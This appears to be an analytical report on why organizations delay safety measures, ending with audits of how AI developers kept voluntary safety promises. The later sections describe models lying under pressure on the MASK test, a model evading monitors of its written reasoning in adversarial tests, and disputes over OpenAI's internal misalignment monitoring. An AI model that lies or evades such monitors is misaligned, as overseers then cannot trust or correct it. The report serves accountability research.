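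If overload is the cause, other work without an immediate deadline will also be late, including cheap items that nobody opposes. The hours recorded for safety work will fall in busy periods and not recover afterward. Managers will blame poor discipline for delays that staff attribute to a lack of time. Overload is a less likely explanation if the measure stayed unfinished through a quiet period, or if the organization had plenty of people but assigned them to other work.

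### Predictable surprises

Repenning and Sterman took the title of their paper, "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened," from a remark by an engineer at a car company. Preventing a crisis earns much less recognition than ending one, because nobody can point to a crisis that didn't happen. Firms that depend on last-minute rescues promote the rescuers, who then favor people like themselves.

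Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins give a broader account of the same problem in *Predictable Surprises* (2004). The term means a disaster that catches leaders unprepared even though they had the information to foresee it. One of their main examples is the attacks of September 11, 2001, which followed years of official warnings about weak airline security. In such cases leaders know there is a problem and that it is getting worse, but fixing it has a definite cost now, while the benefit is uncertain and may come after they have left. Bazerman and Watkins add that people give less weight to the future and prefer to leave things as they are, that organizations scatter responsibility, and that groups which profit from inaction lobby for it. Their account therefore covers leaders who understand a warning and still wait, whom Turner's model leaves out.

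Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and removes a 2 percent yearly chance of a $100 million accident. It saves $2 million a year on average, so the organization should buy it. But a manager who doesn't buy it and leaves after three years has a 94 percent chance of leaving before any accident. Buying it would leave that manager with $1 million less to spend and probably no visible benefit. The organization can therefore end up without the safeguard even if its managers understand the risk.

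The logic of Bazerman and Watkins's account is convincing, but the evidence is weaker because they, like Turner, started from known disasters and looked back for causes. Leaders also pay for many precautions that will never earn them credit. The account predicts delay best where one leader would bear the cost of a measure and someone else would benefit.

To judge whether cost caused a delay, an assessor should look for documents in which leaders accept the case for the measure and then move it to a later budget, especially more than once. Money that appears soon after an accident also suggests that the organization could have paid earlier. It would count against this explanation if the leaders had never been told the measure was late, like the British health secretary who thought pandemic planning was in hand, or if they had published a calculation and openly rejected the measure, as ministers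 did with automatic train protection. Waiting can be sensible when the price of a technology is falling, provided that somebody has estimated the risk of waiting.

### Policies that exist on paper

A leader who wants to postpone the cost of a safety measure can adopt it as policy without carrying it out. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why organizations do this even when nobody intends to deceive. An organization needs the approval of funders, regulators and the public, and it gains approval by having the departments and procedures they expect. When some of these fit badly with daily work, the organization can keep them while letting the work proceed differently, and can avoid checking closely, since that would expose the gap. Sociologists call this separation decoupling. A safety office set up to gain approval can do so without making anything safer.

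Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that growing demands for accountability were pushing organizations to practice what their policies require. They distinguished policy–practice decoupling, in which people don't follow the policy, from means–ends decoupling, in which people follow the policy but it doesn't achieve its purpose. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) also discuss this distinction in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* The official standard for wall panels before the Grenfell fire was an example of means–ends decoupling. This kind is more likely where outsiders can't easily observe what an organization does or measure the results. It is also harder to detect, because the records show full compliance.

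A policy that nobody follows does not prove bad faith. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that companies facing identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without central coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Before accusing managers of pretending, an assessor therefore needs evidence of intent, such as an instruction to publish a policy without funding it.

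A policy that exists only on paper usually has a publication date but no budget, training or record of anyone using it to stop something. The best evidence against decoupling is an occasion when the organization followed the policy to its own disadvantage, such as by delaying a launch or losing a customer. To check for means–ends decoupling, where people follow a policy but it doesn't achieve its purpose, the assessor has to measure the hazard itself and see whether it fell more where people followed the policy than where they did not.

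### Responsible Care

Economists have made this kind of comparison for Responsible Care, a large program that the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association for the industry, created in October 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Every member of the association had to adopt the program's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to reduce waste and releases but not by how much. Companies graded their own progress, and nobody had to check the grades. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

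In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the program's members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used government records of toxic releases between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants. These plants belonged to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. To account for toxicity, King and Lenox divided the pounds released of each chemical by the smallest spill that a company must report. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for fairly harmless ones, so a pound of the former counted 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

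Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the program, and members improved their scores more slowly than nonmembers. The second result is less certain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. That comparison depends on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox therefore warned against claiming that the program had slowed its members' improvement, but they were more confident that it had not sped it up.

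The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years, so a member could truthfully point to its own progress. But after 1990, improvement sped up mainly among nonmembers. Judging whether an organization has kept its promise therefore requires comparing it with organizations that made no such promise. King and Lenox also acknowledged that members might have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

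In a later study of 3,278 plants, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants owned by nonmembers. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same economists estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 percent reduction. Another statistical method gave an estimate of only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

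If both findings are right, the same companies carried out one part of the program and neglected another. One plausible reason is that an explosion can destroy the company's own plant, while the neighbors bear much of the harm from routine pollution. An assessor should therefore judge each measure in a safety policy separately and expect the longest delays on measures that mainly protect outsiders.

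The program's defenders said it had changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), one pointed to a modernized management system that had replaced the old codes and a new security program with outside verification. From 2005 the program required every member to have an outside certifier, which was a fair test of whether the lack of checking had been the main weakness. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. These results make a large average effect less likely, though certification may still have had some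 effect. If certifiers mainly checked management systems, a plant could have passed without polluting any less.

Self-regulation has worked better when backed by a government regulator. King and Lenox noted that the nuclear industry's own safety body had twice passed its assessments of plants to the government regulator, which ordered one shutdown. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective programs rely on impartial evaluation and on either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

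In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when the plants had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through. A company that makes a promise under threat may only want the threat to go away, so an assessor should find out whether the company was under threat when it promised. Frequent inspection after the promise is a better reason to expect results than a threat before it.

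### Where lessons get lost

Organizations also fail to finish measures they chose themselves after something went wrong. In *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013) divided learning into 11 steps in four stages, from reporting an incident to evaluating the remedy. They asked Dutch safety professionals whether their organizations had a formal procedure for each step and how well it worked in practice, and analyzed 303 complete responses from seven sectors.

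| Stage | Respondents who said it worked well | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating and analyzing the incident | 65% | 65% |
| Planning remedies | 60% | 39% |
| Carrying them out | 51% | 20% |
| Evaluating them | 38% | 8% |

Evaluation was the weakest stage, and respondents named it most often as their main bottleneck (20 percent, just ahead of incident reporting at 19 percent). Nearly all organizations had a formal procedure for reporting, but only 53 percent had one for evaluation, and many of those that did evaluate checked only whether somebody had carried out the action.

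Drupsteen and colleagues multiplied the four percentages and concluded that organizations use less than 10 percent of their potential to learn. That figure is unreliable because the percentages count respondents rather than lessons, and multiplying them assumes that an organization good at one stage is no more likely to be good at the next. If the same organizations did well at every stage, up to 38 percent of organizations could have a process that worked from start to finish. The decline from stage to stage is more reliable, though it is also based on the opinions of safety staff, who often do the investigating themselves.

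Three case studies suggest that planned actions get lost among the many others that come out of investigations and audits. Usually nobody had a list of all the actions or had decided which mattered most, so the organizations did whatever they had time and money for. They made quick fixes but often left actions aimed at deeper causes undone. Drupsteen and colleagues found no case in which anyone had checked whether an action prevented further incidents.

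Investigations can add to the overload. In *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care*, an interviewee described incident investigation as an "industry," and participants thought it left less time to act on the findings. *Closing investigations*, on the English health service, concluded that rigid deadlines can encourage staff to close an investigation rather than learn from it. A deadline for finishing the report may therefore do nothing to speed up the remedy.

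An assessor can test for lost lessons by picking several old incidents and tracing each recommendation to the present. Actions without an owner, recommendations that reappear after a later incident, and actions marked "closed" once somebody has issued a memo all suggest that the organization lost the lesson. A recorded decision to reject the recommendation suggests another cause. If a later test shows that the remedy works, the organization did learn.

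### When several causes combine

The effort to redesign the space shuttle's booster joint shows how these causes can make each other worse. Thiokol's task force was overloaded, with five full-time engineers, but the company employed 2,500, so managers had chosen to keep the team small. Asking NASA for more money would have meant admitting that the design had failed, and Thiokol's managers would have faced the consequences immediately. An engineer then gave the task force's existence as one of the reasons for closing the problem. More engineers would have eased the overload, but someone also had to be willing to admit the fault.

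An assessor can sometimes tell the causes of delay apart by looking at what happened after conditions changed. If a measure progressed soon after the team hired people, overload was probably a large part of the cause. If it progressed only when a regulator announced an inspection, the organization had the means all along. If new staff and money produce more documents but don't change the hazard, the policy may be the wrong one, in which case finishing it sooner would not help.

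## What AI developers promised, and what the audits found

AI developers have made two main collective promises about safety, one to the White House in 2023 and one to the British and South Korean governments in 2024. Both were voluntary, and only the 2024 promise had a deadline. Outside groups have since graded the companies. A company can get a low grade because it broke a promise, because it didn't disclose work it had done, or because it never promised what the graders were looking for. Low grades alone therefore don't prove that companies broke their word, though critics sometimes cite them as proof.

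### Eight promises without a deadline

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to:

1. attack their own models to find dangerous behavior, which is called red-teaming;
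2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts and that a thief would need to copy a model;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. make AI-generated sound and images identifiable;
6. report publicly what their models can and cannot do;
7. research risks to society;
8. use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

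The White House said the companies would start "immediately," but nobody set a completion date or defined what would count as finished. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that some of the promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would do it. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released. Read literally, it placed no obligations on a company releasing a weaker model. The September version covered any model that surpassed the company's own previous best.

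Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They searched for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by December 31, 2024, about 17 months after the first signing. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

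OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven scored zero. The 17 percent average counts Palantir as a zero, although the detailed results give it full marks. Using those marks would raise the average to 23 percent.

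A score of zero on security is weak evidence that a company broke its promise. Only the sixth promise, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and describing defenses in detail may help thieves. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had published evidence for each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose something safely. That is a good argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show that companies that published nothing about their security left their models unprotected.

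Public reporting is a better test because the companies promised to publish. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for publishing safety evaluations. The other eleven may have broken this promise, but an assessor would first have to check whether each had released a model powerful enough for it to apply.

Some of the scoring was generous. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, yet received full marks for labeling such material. Leaving out those marks lowers the overall average from 53 to 50 percent. The companies would call other parts of the scoring harsh. Meta said it had met the promise on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. The promise was to "work toward information sharing," which is vague enough to support either reading.

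The study assessed companies only once, so it cannot show when a company finished a measure or whether it would have done so without the promise. Companies in the first group to sign averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for those that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because the promises fitted its existing business better. The study also left out companies that had made no promise, which the research on Responsible Care included.

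### The Seoul deadline

On May 21, 2024, before a summit in Seoul, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in France (AGORA's archive copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). That summit began on February 10, 2025, which gave the companies just under nine months. Each framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached them. Companies could change their approach later if they published their reasons.

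The UK government added more signatories to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on February 7, 2025, three days before the deadline. METR, a nonprofit that introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, counted four late signatories and twelve published frameworks in its March 2025 report, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table combines METR's count with a later list of companies that had published no framework, from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

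| Status | Original 16 signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft only) | Magic, Nvidia |
| Similar document, not counted among the twelve | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework in the later assessment | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

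Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published their frameworks well before the deadline. METR had already compared them in August 2024, and OpenAI told the Paris summit that the framework it published after the November 2023 summit was in line with its Seoul promise. These companies deserve credit for meeting the deadline, although the promise to publish required little they hadn't already done.

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, published a stricter count. It found that ten of the original 16 companies had not fulfilled every part of the promise, and it gave six of them an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Meta was among the ten even though it is on METR's list of companies that have published a framework, because The Midas Project also judged whether the framework contained everything promised.

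METR's own comparison supports part of this criticism. The Seoul promise included a pause commitment, but by March 2025 only six of the twelve frameworks, those of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had conditions for halting both development and deployment. Amazon, Magic and Naver had conditions for halting only one of the two. Cohere, Nvidia and xAI had neither, so their frameworks lacked something the Seoul text called for. xAI released the final version of its framework in August 2025, about six months after the deadline.

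The clearest delays are at the companies that have published no safety framework. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had not published one by June 3, 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, finished collecting evidence. They had promised to produce one within nine months and were almost 16 months late. Inflection is also on the list of companies without a framework, although the UK government's press release at the signing featured its co-founder Reid Hoffman and included a statement about looking forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France.

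The Seoul promise covered only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so any of these companies that makes no such model could argue that it had nothing to publish. An assessor should accept this argument only from a company that made it openly, since the signatories had promised to explain any change of approach. Sending a framework privately to a regulator would not be enough, because the promise was to publish it. DeepSeek and Alibaba also have no framework, but they are not late because they never signed.

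### How strong are the frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues, at the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them equally among identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them and governing the work. They scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, giving more credit for a definite promise than for a statement that the company "may consider" something.

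Anthropic scored 34 percent and OpenAI 33, while Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best score any company earned on each criterion would get 54 percent. For example, if one company scored 80 and 20 percent on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 20 and 80, each would average 50 percent, but a framework combining their best scores would get 80.

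The 54 percent figure is evidence against companies' claims that stronger commitments are impractical, because at least one competitor has already put each of them in writing. The figure may be somewhat too high, since taking the best of twelve scores favors any that the graders set too generously. It also doesn't show whether one company has the resources to carry out all the commitments at once.

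A company can have a weak framework without breaking its promises. For example, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, but the signatories had agreed in Seoul only to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources. The findings on thresholds are more serious, because the signatories had agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed one. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and companies often defined thresholds with words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them.

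If a threshold is vague, nobody can tell when a model has reached it, which makes it harder to prove that a safeguard is overdue. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. This gives companies a reason to follow the rules they publish, but it may also lead them to write fewer firm rules.

The rankings depend partly on what the graders counted. SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, 20. Another assessor, AI Lab Watch, also gave Google DeepMind 20 percent but gave Meta only 5. SaferAI looked only at the wording of the frameworks, while other assessments also counted material such as research and model cards. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that it ranked third with 24 percent. The scores still have some value, but differences of a few points mean little.

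### What the report cards measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that ranged from tests for dangerous abilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area, and not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table compares the results with the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

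| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Change | Summer 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | F |
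| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | n/a | F |

OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C, but its score fell by only 0.03. The institute's scorecard and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both list the grade as a C, while one passage of the institute's report still lists the same score as a C+. The three leading companies' scores have hardly changed since winter, though they had improved before that. The institute's first index, in December 2024, gave Anthropic a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, and Meta an F, according to the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*.

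The larger falls at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss, but they don't necessarily mean that either company became half as careful in six months. The institute had added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one expert. xAI also failed for the first time to return the institute's survey, which counts as one of the indicators.

The bigger problem for judging delay is that the experts graded companies against a general standard of good practice instead of the companies' own promises. DeepSeek and Mistral both received an F for safety frameworks, although only Mistral had promised to publish one. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe, but refusing to endorse it is not delay. The experts also have strong views. One of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called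 the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the results.

A few of the index's findings do concern timing or changed promises. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. The experts found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. An assessor needs the wording of the original promise and the date of the change to count either finding as delay, and an overall grade doesn't include that information.

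### Who has checked from outside

All these assessments relied mainly on what companies chose to publish. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports so that companies controlled their own scores. The Future of Life Institute used journalism and survey answers, but only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and the institute had to assume that official reports were truthful. It could not judge how much companies spent on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. Nearly three years after the first companies promised the White House to protect those weights, the institute could not tell whether they had.

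The experts found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Some outside testing took place, but developers sometimes paid the testers, and several disclosed little about whether the testers were free to publish. Internal checks were not much better documented, and seven of the twelve frameworks SaferAI assessed scored zero on internal audit.

Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, listing what they have done about each part. They praised Anthropic for a web page that already matches its commitments to its actions. Dated entries on such a page would let outsiders calculate how long each measure took to implement, but the company would still decide when a measure counts as complete. Outsiders would need access to the company's systems to confirm the completion date of a measure such as securing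 model weights.

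## Tests, reports and resources that came late, incomplete or not at all

When a company's promise and the result are both public, determining whether the company broke that promise is easier than determining how safe it is overall. The Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul promises, has accused xAI, Google and OpenAI of breaking several of their own rules on testing, reporting and safeguards. Gallagher summarizes the allegations in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The companies' own frameworks and system cards support some of these allegations much better than others.

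### xAI's late framework

xAI, which makes the Grok models, owed a safety framework by February 10, 2025 under the Seoul promise. On that date xAI (2025) published an eight-page draft in which the limits were still placeholders. On a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons, for instance, the limit was "X%," with 65 percent as an example. The draft applied only to future models that xAI had not begun to develop, so it covered nothing the company was then offering or building. xAI planned to release an updated version "within three months."

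xAI (2025) published the complete framework on August 20, 2025, 191 days after the Seoul deadline and more than three months after its own deadline. The implementation lag was 15 months, counting from May 2024, when xAI signed the promise. These dates come from xAI's own documents and are not in dispute.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, during the overrun. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, the model had no meaningful protections at first. It still answered a request for instructions for making sarin, a nerve gas, about a week after xAI said it had added some. This was one blogger's informal test, and by the time of the post the model had stopped answering, but it suggests that more than the paperwork was late.

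xAI's complete framework contained only two numerical limits, although the draft had listed example limits for six tests of dangerous knowledge alone. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie on fewer than half the questions in a test called MASK. xAI said it planned to add more limits but gave no date.

### A limit that xAI exceeded within a week

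MASK tests a model on the same fact twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The test then repeats the question without the role. The score is the share of questions on which the model contradicts a belief it holds consistently.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, reported that the company's new programming model had scored 71.9 percent. xAI released the model despite this score. Its announcement said it had "quietly released" the model under a codename the week before, so people were already using it around when xAI published the limit.

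xAI gave its reasons in the model card. It expected people to use the model for programming rather than as a general assistant, so the score did "not currently pose serious concerns." It added that the model knew less about dangerous subjects than Grok 4. But xAI had stated the limit without an exception for programming models. It also acknowledged in the same card that customers could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running the usual tests. Gallagher argues that losing control is if anything a greater risk with a programming model, which can take actions as well as answer questions. The February draft had allowed for releases whose benefits outweighed a bad result on one test, but xAI did not make that argument here.

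The evidence of a broken rule is stronger here than in the other cases because xAI itself wrote the limit and reported the score, though it did not acknowledge a breach.

The breach is better evidence of how xAI treats its own rules than of how dangerous the model was. The AI Lab Watch post argues that lying under pressure has almost nothing to do with whether a model would secretly pursue its own goals, and that a 50 percent limit would be far too high even if the two were related. A model can also pass the test by dodging questions. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied on 63 percent of the questions and answered honestly on only 14 percent, which leaves 23 percent on which it did neither.

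Later models scored close to the limit. Microsoft's catalog page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists 47 percent for Grok 4 Fast when it reasons before answering and 63 percent when it doesn't, so whether it passes depends on the setting. Gallagher reports 49 percent for Grok 4.1 Thinking. In December 2025, xAI (2025) kept the limit in a revised framework and repeated its plan to add others. By the time of the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI was using a modified version of MASK, so the newer scores are hard to compare with the old limit.

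The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30, 2026, has no numerical limits. xAI now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The extra limits it had planned since August 2025 never appeared, though the plan had no date and so was a weak commitment. The Future of Life Institute had found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. If that is correct, the honesty limit may never have constrained a release.

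### Google and the meaning of "release"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and published its model card 22 days later, on April 16. It had promised the White House in 2023 to report publicly on significant new models. Google said the card came later because the March release was experimental. It declared the model generally available on June 17, so by that measure the card came two months before the release.

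In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promise over this release. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The 2023 promise concerned public releases and made no exception for experimental ones. A model card is also most useful when people start using a model, whatever the company calls that stage. On that basis, Google delivered the card late, but only by three weeks.

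The second case concerns Deep Think, a mode in which Google's Gemini models spend longer on a problem. On February 12, 2026, Google released an update that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance."

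The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that the Deep Think update ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" confirming that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

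That suspicion rests on timing and on the jump in the score. The timing is suggestive, but one score comes from a mode that spends extra time on each problem and the other from a model working normally, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. More importantly, the wording Gallagher quotes requires Google to carry out evaluations, and Google says it did. Outsiders had no published results for seven days. Google's first answer was incomplete at best, but the charge that it skipped the tests is unproven.

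### The disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model with High ability in cybersecurity can, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The framework requires safeguards for such a model, including some against misuse by customers. For "large-scale internal deployment," meaning widespread use by OpenAI's own staff, it requires safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

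OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The card also describes OpenAI's monitoring of the model's internal use, which had begun five months earlier. The monitoring checked the model's work after the fact, so it could not stop harm in progress. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitoring fell short of what a formal report on internal safeguards would require.

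OpenAI said the framework did not yet require those safeguards. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then said the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed.

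The framework gives OpenAI some support. The column describing the danger, next to the list of safeguards, says that a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its other protections "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. One can reasonably read the safeguard as a response to that combination.

But the list of safeguards itself has no such condition. Another entry in the framework already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with High ability in any tracked area, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity entry would largely repeat it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post that predates the dispute, treats cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

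OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It could not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cybersecurity ability, but it applied the safeguards against misuse because it could not rule this out. On autonomy, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test, yet it did not apply the other safeguards because it lacked evidence that they were needed. The system card does contain some evidence of autonomy. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model on hard cybersecurity tasks, the model was still finding new results after tens of hours.

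The critics' reading of the text is better, although OpenAI's is not absurd. OpenAI concedes that the wording was unclear, that its monitoring was below the standard and that its tests of autonomy were weak, and denies only that the standard applied. The timing, which the assessor asked about, counts against OpenAI, because the company clarified the rule in the same document that announced the model, after the safeguard would have been due. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with California's SB 53, and the state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

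### Risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it reviews a model's risk tiers before accepting the remaining risk, and that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting when the model launches.

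OpenAI launched a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of their system cards assigned a tier in any category. The Midas Project called this at least three violations. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations.

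OpenAI promised less than the accusation suggests. It committed to publishing details of its assessments, which may or may not include the tier, and it said it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable." It has not defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, so it could not have assigned one. Even when a system card doesn't list a tier, OpenAI may have considered the tiers internally.

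The omission makes little practical difference for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, because the definitions of Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the older framework's High and Critical levels, sometimes word for word. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and a reader who compares the documents can work out that this corresponds to Tier 3.

Loss of control can't be compared in this way, because the older framework has no equivalent category. The new framework describes a Tier 2 model as one that works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model could evade such monitors in adversarial tests. Most of this evidence came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors, and the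 company found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall. OpenAI should have explained how these findings relate to its tiers, even though they don't prove that Astra belongs in Tier 2.

OpenAI's best defense is that it called the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory," except those for risks from AI that improves itself. This could excuse a tentative assessment, but hardly the lack of any assessment across three launches. OpenAI published extensive test results on time but, on the reported evidence, left out the classification that its framework had led readers to expect, so this is a case of partial delivery.

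### A fifth of the computing power

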